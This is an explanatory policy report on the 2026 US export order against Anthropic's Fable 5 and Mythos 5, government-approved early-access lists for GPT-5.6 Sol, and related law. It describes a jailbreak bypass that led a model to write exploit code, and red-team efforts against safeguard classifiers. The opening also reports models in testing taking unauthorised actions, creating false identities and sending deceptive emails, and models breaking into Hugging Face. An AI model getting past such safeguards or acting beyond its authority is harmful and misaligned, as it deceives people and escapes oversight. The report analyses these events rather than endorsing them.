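Testing can do harm even without a leak. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards turned off. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it began to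 build new network controls. CAISI also tests models with reduced safeguards, so it needs similar protection.

Delay is a more ordinary drawback. A month matters when companies release models every few weeks, especially to a small developer that depends on one product. Thirty days is still a modest delay for a model that could be used to attack banks or hospitals, if the government uses the time well. The longer-term risk is the unspecified stage that follows, when officials could keep asking for more time or fewer partners without ever refusing permission.

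The hidden criteria seem harder to defend than the delay. Anyone can calculate a chip's total processing performance and look up whether it needs a licence, but a developer can't do the same for a model. A developer that thinks the NSA is wrong also has little recourse, since the order creates no rights that companies could enforce in court. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to score low on questions they had seen. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the names of the offices that decide, or the grounds for choosing a trusted partner, which the government also withholds. Publishing those would do little harm and would let smaller companies prepare.

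Review shortly before launch also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing, and one of those models was unreleased. A framework for requesting nearly finished models would not have brought that model to the government in time. The September accord's controls address this problem more directly because they apply during training, but the companies check themselves.

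Finally, a developer may not feel free to refuse early access. Federal agencies buy a lot of AI, and the Pentagon had already shown in February 2026 that it would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. If the Pentagon also tested every model that federal, state and local governments use, as officials discussed in the spring, a company that declined early access could be shut out of much of the public sector. The order does not link early access to government contracts, and the evidence for such pressure is indirect. But a company that wants government customers has good reason to take part even if no official mentions a contract.

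## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, ten days after President Trump signed an order that kept government testing voluntary, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Government testers had already examined one of the models. The restriction forced Anthropic to withdraw both, and it shut them down for all customers that night. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

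### The launch and the testing before it

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

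The guardrails rely heavily on classifiers that detect dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably harmless. As a result, a "jailbreak" can get past the safeguards without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Minor ones let through requests that are very unlikely to do harm, narrow harmful ones unlock a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

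In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did acknowledge that the British institute had made early progress towards one, Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reported. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that officials did not object.

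The NSA, however, was pushing for emergency export controls even before the launch, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's growing list of Mythos users had damaged its relations with security officials. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the South Korean company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

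### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. After the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that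 officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the government may have prompted the report. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Sources on Anthropic's side said the company had no warning of a national security threat before a call at 1 p.m. Officials then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving further details. In calls with officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

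Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, nearly three hours after the deadline. The letter required the company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model, and to apply for each licence individually, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

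### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed American citizens to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were American. The R Street Institute pointed out that customers sign up with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for their nationality. An IP address gives an approximate location, which a user can easily disguise, and it can't distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American at the next desk. Some customers also build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic may not know who is using Claude through them.

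The deemed-export rule extends export law to foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports for a few business customers, but not in one evening, and the letter took effect immediately. With criminal penalties possible, the company had little reason to risk a violation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

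Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials used export controls to get the models shut down for everyone, knowing Anthropic could comply no other way. Officials had already asked Anthropic that Friday to withdraw the models altogether, which supports this argument. Commerce had no general power to recall an AI model. It could restrict exports, though lawyers dispute whether that power covers remote use.

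Nationality mattered more inside Anthropic, since a company knows who its employees are. Anthropic said the order covered its foreign staff, many of whom needed the models for their work. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights would affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and might shut out researchers needed to fix the problem. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had avoided this by exempting developers' regular foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would drive many Chinese-born researchers back to China. The order lasted less than three weeks, too short to test his prediction.

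### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science advisory council and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case on June 13. He presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Anthropic gave its version on June 12 and added detail on June 30.

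| Point in dispute | David Sacks | Anthropic and its sources |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass exposed | Mythos's advanced hacking abilities | Simple flaws that weaker models could also find |
| How serious it was | It could make a cyber weapon usable | It was narrow and gave attackers nothing unique to Mythos |
| What officials asked for | A fix or withdrawal | Withdrawal within 90 minutes |
| Why both models went offline | Amodei refused the request | The order left no other way to comply |

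Anthropic said at first that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. By June 30 it had tested more models and said that its own Opus 4.8 could also find them, as could Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability Amazon had demonstrated in it, because they could use other models, including a Chinese one that Washington could not withdraw.

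Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, presumably expecting a favourable opinion. Testers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, later examined both the original and the improved safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their reported view of the original safeguards is surprising because Commerce had restricted the model.

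The comparison with other models may reveal little about what Fable 5 could do with harder code once someone had bypassed its safeguards. If the flaws it identified in the code Amazon used were easy to find, a weak model and a strong one would get similar results. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. Officials had little time to check that claim on June 12, and Anthropic's first statement did not mention that the model had written code to exploit a vulnerability.

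Sacks's account does not explain the whole order either. Mythos 5's vetted users already had a model with fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic could not have met that condition by fixing Fable 5. The inclusion of Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were also worried about its foreign users, as the NSA reportedly was.

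Semafor reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. It was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass. However, Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders had gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach.

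Officials also blamed the company's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that one official spoke of its "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A full fix in 90 minutes was unrealistic, since Anthropic announced its improved classifier only on June 30. But it could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while both sides studied the report. In hindsight, a pause would have harmed the company less than the shutdown did, although it would also have meant accepting that a narrow bypass was enough reason to withdraw a model.

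### The suspicion of retaliation

Many observers saw the order as punishment for a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, after the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never applied to an American business. Kahn dates the declaration to early March.

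The designation barred the armed forces from using the models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic told customers that it did not affect other uses. The company was challenging the designation in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the export order by recalling that the Pentagon had "kicked" Anthropic out of its building, and wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move."

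The choice of target also looked suspicious. The government restricted only Anthropic's models, although the company said GPT-5.5 could produce the same results. Sacks had previously accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of frightening people about AI to win favourable regulation. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme national security policy.

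Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but a denial from inside the administration is weak evidence. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and that is stronger evidence. Other companies also called, and the NSA reportedly wanted controls before Amazon had found anything. Officials had let the launch go ahead and left Anthropic's other models alone. Two weeks later, the administration also pressed OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6.

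An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. This would explain why the order did not cover GPT-5.5, but it seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the bypass revealed nothing specific to Mythos.

The evidence suggests that officials already distrusted Anthropic and were unwilling to accept its explanation on a busy Friday afternoon, more than it suggests a planned act of revenge. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, likewise treated the clash as a disagreement over how to manage new model releases. The Pentagon dispute may still have made the outcome harsher, and Hegseth's comment shows that at least one cabinet member welcomed it.

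### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14. According to an Axios report noted by the programmer Willison (2026), the group due to meet Commerce officials the next day included Logan Graham, who leads the company's testing for dangerous abilities, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The talks had reached an impasse by June 16. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei kept his distance. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that people familiar with the talks said this reduced friction.

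On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described these partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30, 18 days after the original order, Commerce told Anthropic that "a license is no longer required" to export or transfer either model, including to foreigners in the United States. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted the letter, and Anthropic confirmed the decision the same day.

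| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | A set of approved US organisations |
| From July 1 | General public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Before the restrictions ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. The 99% figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

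Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the end of the restrictions to security commitments by the company. Some of these commitments extended work already under way, and it is unclear which ones Commerce had required.

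The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions, it said it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to more Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply them, but it had just learned that officials could impose restrictions if they disliked its choice of partners.

### The power Amodei had asked for

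On June 10, two days before the letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law under which the government could "block or deter deployment" of a dangerous model. Amodei compared the law to aircraft regulation. Qualified outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

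Cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order. "If you describe your product as a munition in every press release," he wrote, a government will eventually believe it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also noted that Amodei had used Mythos as his main example of the danger from frontier models.

But the June order had little in common with his proposal apart from the power to stop a model. Commerce published no threshold for action and no assessment of the danger. Outside testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch, and officials had not used the results to stop it. Anthropic's June 12 response was therefore consistent with the essay. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts". Officials could reply that Congress had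 passed no such law and they couldn't wait for one.

Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June 2026 bypass would score low on the first two. A common scale would have let both sides argue about specific criteria instead of whether a jailbreak was "serious".

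The draft also shows that a company and a government may still disagree about when to act. Anthropic promises immediate action on the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government that wants to prevent such an attack would need to act earlier, with less evidence.

### Whether the order made anyone safer

The security case rests on the underlying model's capabilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. InfoQ (2026) reports that defenders using Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. If attackers could find the same flaws before defenders repaired them, even a few weeks' delay could matter. Officials also could not know on June 12 whether someone would soon extend Amazon's bypass into something worse,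 and withdrawing a model is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a bank.

That justifies a short pause better than it justifies the order Commerce wrote. Attackers could still use other models to do what Amazon had demonstrated. Meanwhile, approved defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks and other partners lost it for longer, although the bypass did not concern them. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which implies that these users still had the older Mythos Preview and probably lost only the improvements in Mythos 5. Moussouris argued that models must be able to help defenders find flaws in this way, or defence won't keep up with attack. The new classifier has a similar but lasting effect on Fable 5 users, because it blocks more of their harmless work.

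The order's effect on disclosure is harder to measure. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make AI companies less open with the government. Anthropic had told officials about its launch and let them test the safeguards, but the government still issued the order. Because a report of one narrow flaw led to a product's removal from the market within two days, developers have a reason to keep such reports quiet, and their rivals have a reason to take them directly to the government.

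Publicly, Anthropic did the opposite of what Murphy feared. It promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and opened a programme through which outside researchers can report them. But it did so while trying to restore two of its most valuable products, after filing to sell shares to the public. Other companies may have drawn different lessons, and it will be hard to tell how much they choose not to disclose.

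Commerce does not seem to have used the power this way again, as no second export order against a named model had come to light by early December. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1 and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the next version is also on general sale. Another order against a popular model already on the market would be hard to hide, but the public might never learn of a private letter sent before a launch. In June an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration first.

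## GPT-5.6 Sol and the list of approved customers

For the next major launch, the administration made a request instead of issuing an export order. On June 26, 2026, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and said that officials had asked it to start with a small group of customers. About 20 organisations had the model for 13 days before the public did. In July, CNBC reported that the White House would now decide who got early access to any new frontier model. The White House denied the report, and the autumn's releases do not show which account is correct.

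### The launch of June 26

OpenAI presented three models: Sol, its strongest; Terra, a mid-range model; and Luna, a fast and cheap one. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. The first customers could use the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not in ChatGPT.

The company described these customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only saw the names. Reporters described a stronger role for the government. O'Brien (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the administration could use Sol. The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer, and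 called this the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

OpenAI did not name any of the roughly 20 customers. The Stack reported that they got access through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the approved organisations could also use versions whose relaxed safeguards interfere less with legitimate security work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the launch. The company complied but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Representative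 Lori Trahan objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one, with no law, process or oversight.

The security case for holding Sol back was reasonable. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, with about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol remained below the company's highest threshold for cyber risk.

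The case for restricting Terra was weaker, since OpenAI described its performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. But OpenAI also found that all three models became much better at hacking when they had more time to reason, so a general comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't show that Terra was as safe.

Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began the public release on July 9, after the administration approved it. CAISI had evaluated the model in the meantime, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval process. He called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

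Under the June executive order, the government examines a model before any other partner gets it, but about 20 customers were already using Sol while government testing continued. That shortened the wait for everyone else. But if CAISI had found a serious problem, those customers would already have had access.

### From company lists to a government list

Until June, developers mostly chose their own early users. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing, though officials had begun to object to some of its choices. OpenAI's equivalent was Daybreak, announced on May 11 with partners including Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Oracle, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*.

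Daybreak offered GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards by default. Users OpenAI had verified could get a version called GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber. A specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available only in a limited release, ITPro reported. OpenAI planned to expand access to its most capable models over time, working with industry and government partners, according to CyberScoop.

Companies applied to become Daybreak partners by filling in a form. OpenAI reviewed the forms, contacted applicants whose work seemed a good fit, and helped them build and test their products. The government had no formal part in these steps.

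CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on July 17, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. One of them said that future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. The change left the future of both Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

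A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that companies took part in tests and meetings by choice, and that they alone decided when and how widely to release a model.

This is largely correct as a statement of law, because the June order left OpenAI free to refuse the officials' request, but it is hard to accept as a description of what happened with Sol. OpenAI publicly attributed the limited launch to that request. It agreed while the government was keeping two of Anthropic's models off the market, so it would have needed a very good reason to refuse.

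The evidence for a permanent government veto is weaker and comes mainly from CNBC's two anonymous sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) made the same claim the next day but relied on the CNBC report, so it adds no independent support. Officials very probably controlled the list for Sol, but it is much less certain that they have controlled every list since.

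### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

One of CNBC's sources linked the new power to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The June order had required the Treasury to set it up within 30 days, but the White House launched it on July 14, nearly two weeks late.

AI models can find flaws faster than people can sort and repair them, and several companies may find the same one. Suppose three banks scan open-source software they all use, and each reports the same flaw. The volunteers who maintain the software then have to read three reports and work out that they describe one problem. A clearinghouse can combine the reports, check that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and make sure all three banks hear about the repair.

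Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws when it launched, according to The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). It cannot order a company to fix anything. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. But the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Data protection matters because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker.

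The law firm K&L Gates (2026) saw signs of an early emphasis on banks, but other industries can take part. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, joined, and its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* told members how to apply to participate directly.

Companies may hesitate to report the flaws they find. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that shares details of its flaws with Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A 2015 law protects companies that share such information, but K&L Gates noted in July that its main protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026.

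The launch announcement gives Gold Eagle no role in choosing who can use a model. K&L Gates also concluded that it leaves the order's separate process for frontier models unchanged. CNBC's source may have been describing an informal connection. Bessent's department runs the clearinghouse, and he took part in the decision on Sol. Organisations that already repair flaws through Gold Eagle would be natural candidates for early access to the next model.

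### How an organisation becomes a trusted partner

Under the order, developers and the government select trusted partners together. Vigliarolo (2026) reported in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that this arrangement worried policy experts when President Trump signed the order. Before the framework was completed in August, Axios wrote that it should identify the partners. After officials had briefed companies on the framework, Axios reported that it was still unclear who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could.

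The confusion continued into September, when The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership in the programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were uncertain about it.

Companies add to the difficulty by using the same words for their own programmes. Through Fairwind, Google gives the security teams of its own trusted partners access to its hacking models. Fairwind had more than 650 partners worldwide, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team, and Google checks its security history and ethical record. Under the conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only internal security teams may use the models, and partners must track which employees do so and may not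 share or resell access.

Daybreak's partner programme was more generous in this respect, because partners could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the security products they sold.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | GPT-5.6 preview | Google's Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a partner | The organisation applies | Probably OpenAI | The organisation applies |
| Who approves it | OpenAI | The administration, according to press reports | Google |
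| What the partner may do | Build the model into security products | Use the models through the API and Codex | Use the models in internal security teams |
| How long it has an advantage | No fixed period | 13 days | 13 days for Gemini 4 Carbon |

The entries for the GPT-5.6 preview are the least certain. OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part, which suggests that the company drew up the list and officials reviewed it. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said whether officials rejected anyone or added names. It is also unclear whether an organisation that was not admitted could ask for a reason or apply again for the next model.

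### The autumn releases

Google gave the government access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before announcing it on July 21, according to Fortune (2026). It then offered the model only to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google published neither its selection criteria nor a date for general release.

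OpenAI started a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A phased release alone doesn't show that officials asked for one, because developers also release models in stages to test safeguards or because they lack the computing power to serve everyone at once.

The launch of Gemini 4 Carbon most closely resembled Sol's. Google announced the model on October 28 as its strongest, with particular strengths in cybersecurity (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It first gave access to some cyber defenders and planned to add Fairwind partners gradually. Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Developers, businesses and consumers got access on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

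The public therefore waited 13 days, as long as for Sol. But Google gave early access through its own programme and did not attribute the limit to a government request. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) described the first users only as cybersecurity companies. Officials may have seen or approved their names, but Google's participation in testing is not evidence that officials chose the customers.

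GPT-6.2 Astra had no public waiting period. OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT users, in Codex and in the API on November 17, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The government could still have tested it beforehand, since neither OpenAI nor the government has to announce such a review.

Less is known about Anthropic's November models. The research group Epoch AI gave November 9 as the release date of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic had restricted the previous Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners. It is unclear whether officials helped choose the users of Mythos 5.2 or delayed either model.

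| Model | First release in 2026 | Wider release | Known reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, about 20 customers | July 9 | Government request |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, cyber defenders | November 10 | Google's staged release; government role unclear |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, general public | Same day | No public delay |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, paying users and developers | Same day | No public delay |
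| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved | OpenAI's own safety tests |

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a late or missing release is poor evidence of government pressure. On September 28 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters did not attribute the decision to the administration. Shelving Astra also kept it from customers for longer than the government's request had delayed Sol.

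### Who benefits from a head start

Early access can help far more organisations than those on the list. If a software maker uses a new model to find and repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whereas a bank that uses the model on its private systems mainly protects itself and its customers. A good list would include many software makers and open-source projects. OpenAI had recruited more than 30 such projects, including Python and the widely used file-transfer tool cURL, to a separate effort called Patch the Planet. OpenAI hasn't named Sol's first customers, so outsiders can't tell whether that list was equally well chosen.

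Thirteen days is also a short time to repair software. If a partner found a serious flaw on the third day and its developers finished a tested repair on the tenth, other organisations would have three days to install it before attackers could use the model. A large company can manage that for an urgent flaw, but a hospital with old equipment probably can't. The preview may have been more useful for testing Sol's safeguards, which OpenAI gave as one of its purposes, than for repairing software.

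The commercial advantage of early access is easier to see. Sol is a general model, and OpenAI promoted it for coding and biology as well as security. Unless OpenAI imposed undisclosed conditions, an approved customer could use it for ordinary programming while its competitors waited. OpenAI began releasing the stronger GPT-6 Astra 69 days after Sol's preview started, so Sol's first customers had exclusive access for almost a fifth of those 69 days. The advantage from one release isn't large, but it would add up if the same companies were on every list.

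Security companies have the most to gain, because they can build a product around a new model before their rivals have access to it. Google's conditions reduce this advantage, because a partner that may use a model only in its internal security team gets most of the defensive benefit but much less of the commercial benefit. The government could ask for similar conditions whenever it requests a restricted launch.

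Companies' own lists can be unfair too. CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major business customers, whom developers have an interest in pleasing. But an organisation that OpenAI turns down can try Google or Anthropic, whereas if officials approve every list, one refusal could shut it out of all the leading American models. The government may also acquire a financial interest in these decisions. According to Quartz, Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. With such a stake, the government would profit from delays to OpenAI's competitors.

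Later tests raise doubts about whether the strictest limits applied to the most dangerous models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models could carry out new kinds of attack on a well-defended corporate network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Yet the government had asked OpenAI to limit Sol to about 20 customers, while Astra went on general sale at once. OpenAI may have had better safeguards by November, and officials may have tested Astra privately. Defenders had also had several more months to prepare. But officials may simply have been more cautious in June, when they were reacting to the first models of this kind, days after the dispute over Fable 5.

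## Whether using a model remotely is an export, and what Congress has proposed

Officials' requests to developers had more force after June 12, when Commerce showed it could take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Commerce acted under export law, so its power to do this again depends on whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot probably isn't an export under existing law. Commerce has a much better claim to control a model's weights, and a plausible claim to control some of its answers. No court is known to have decided the question, and Congress has considered several bills that would change the answer or make it matter less.

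### The powers Commerce cited

For the first few days lawyers had to guess at the legal basis of the letter. Just Security thought Commerce had probably used its power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein, writing on June 15, expected it to rely on the EAR but did not know which part. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two provisions:

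- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a section of the EAR under which BIS can tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia;
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of ECRA under which Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Section 744.22 let Commerce act privately and at once, and it applies to any item under the EAR, even if the item isn't on the control list. But it is poorly suited to a worldwide ban, because it concerns the intelligence services of a few countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. Commerce could answer that diverted items usually pass through third countries, and that a Chinese intelligence officer could use an account opened in Canada. That would be a good reason to require a licence for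 a suspicious Canadian customer, but a weaker reason to require one for all Canadians. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using the section against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

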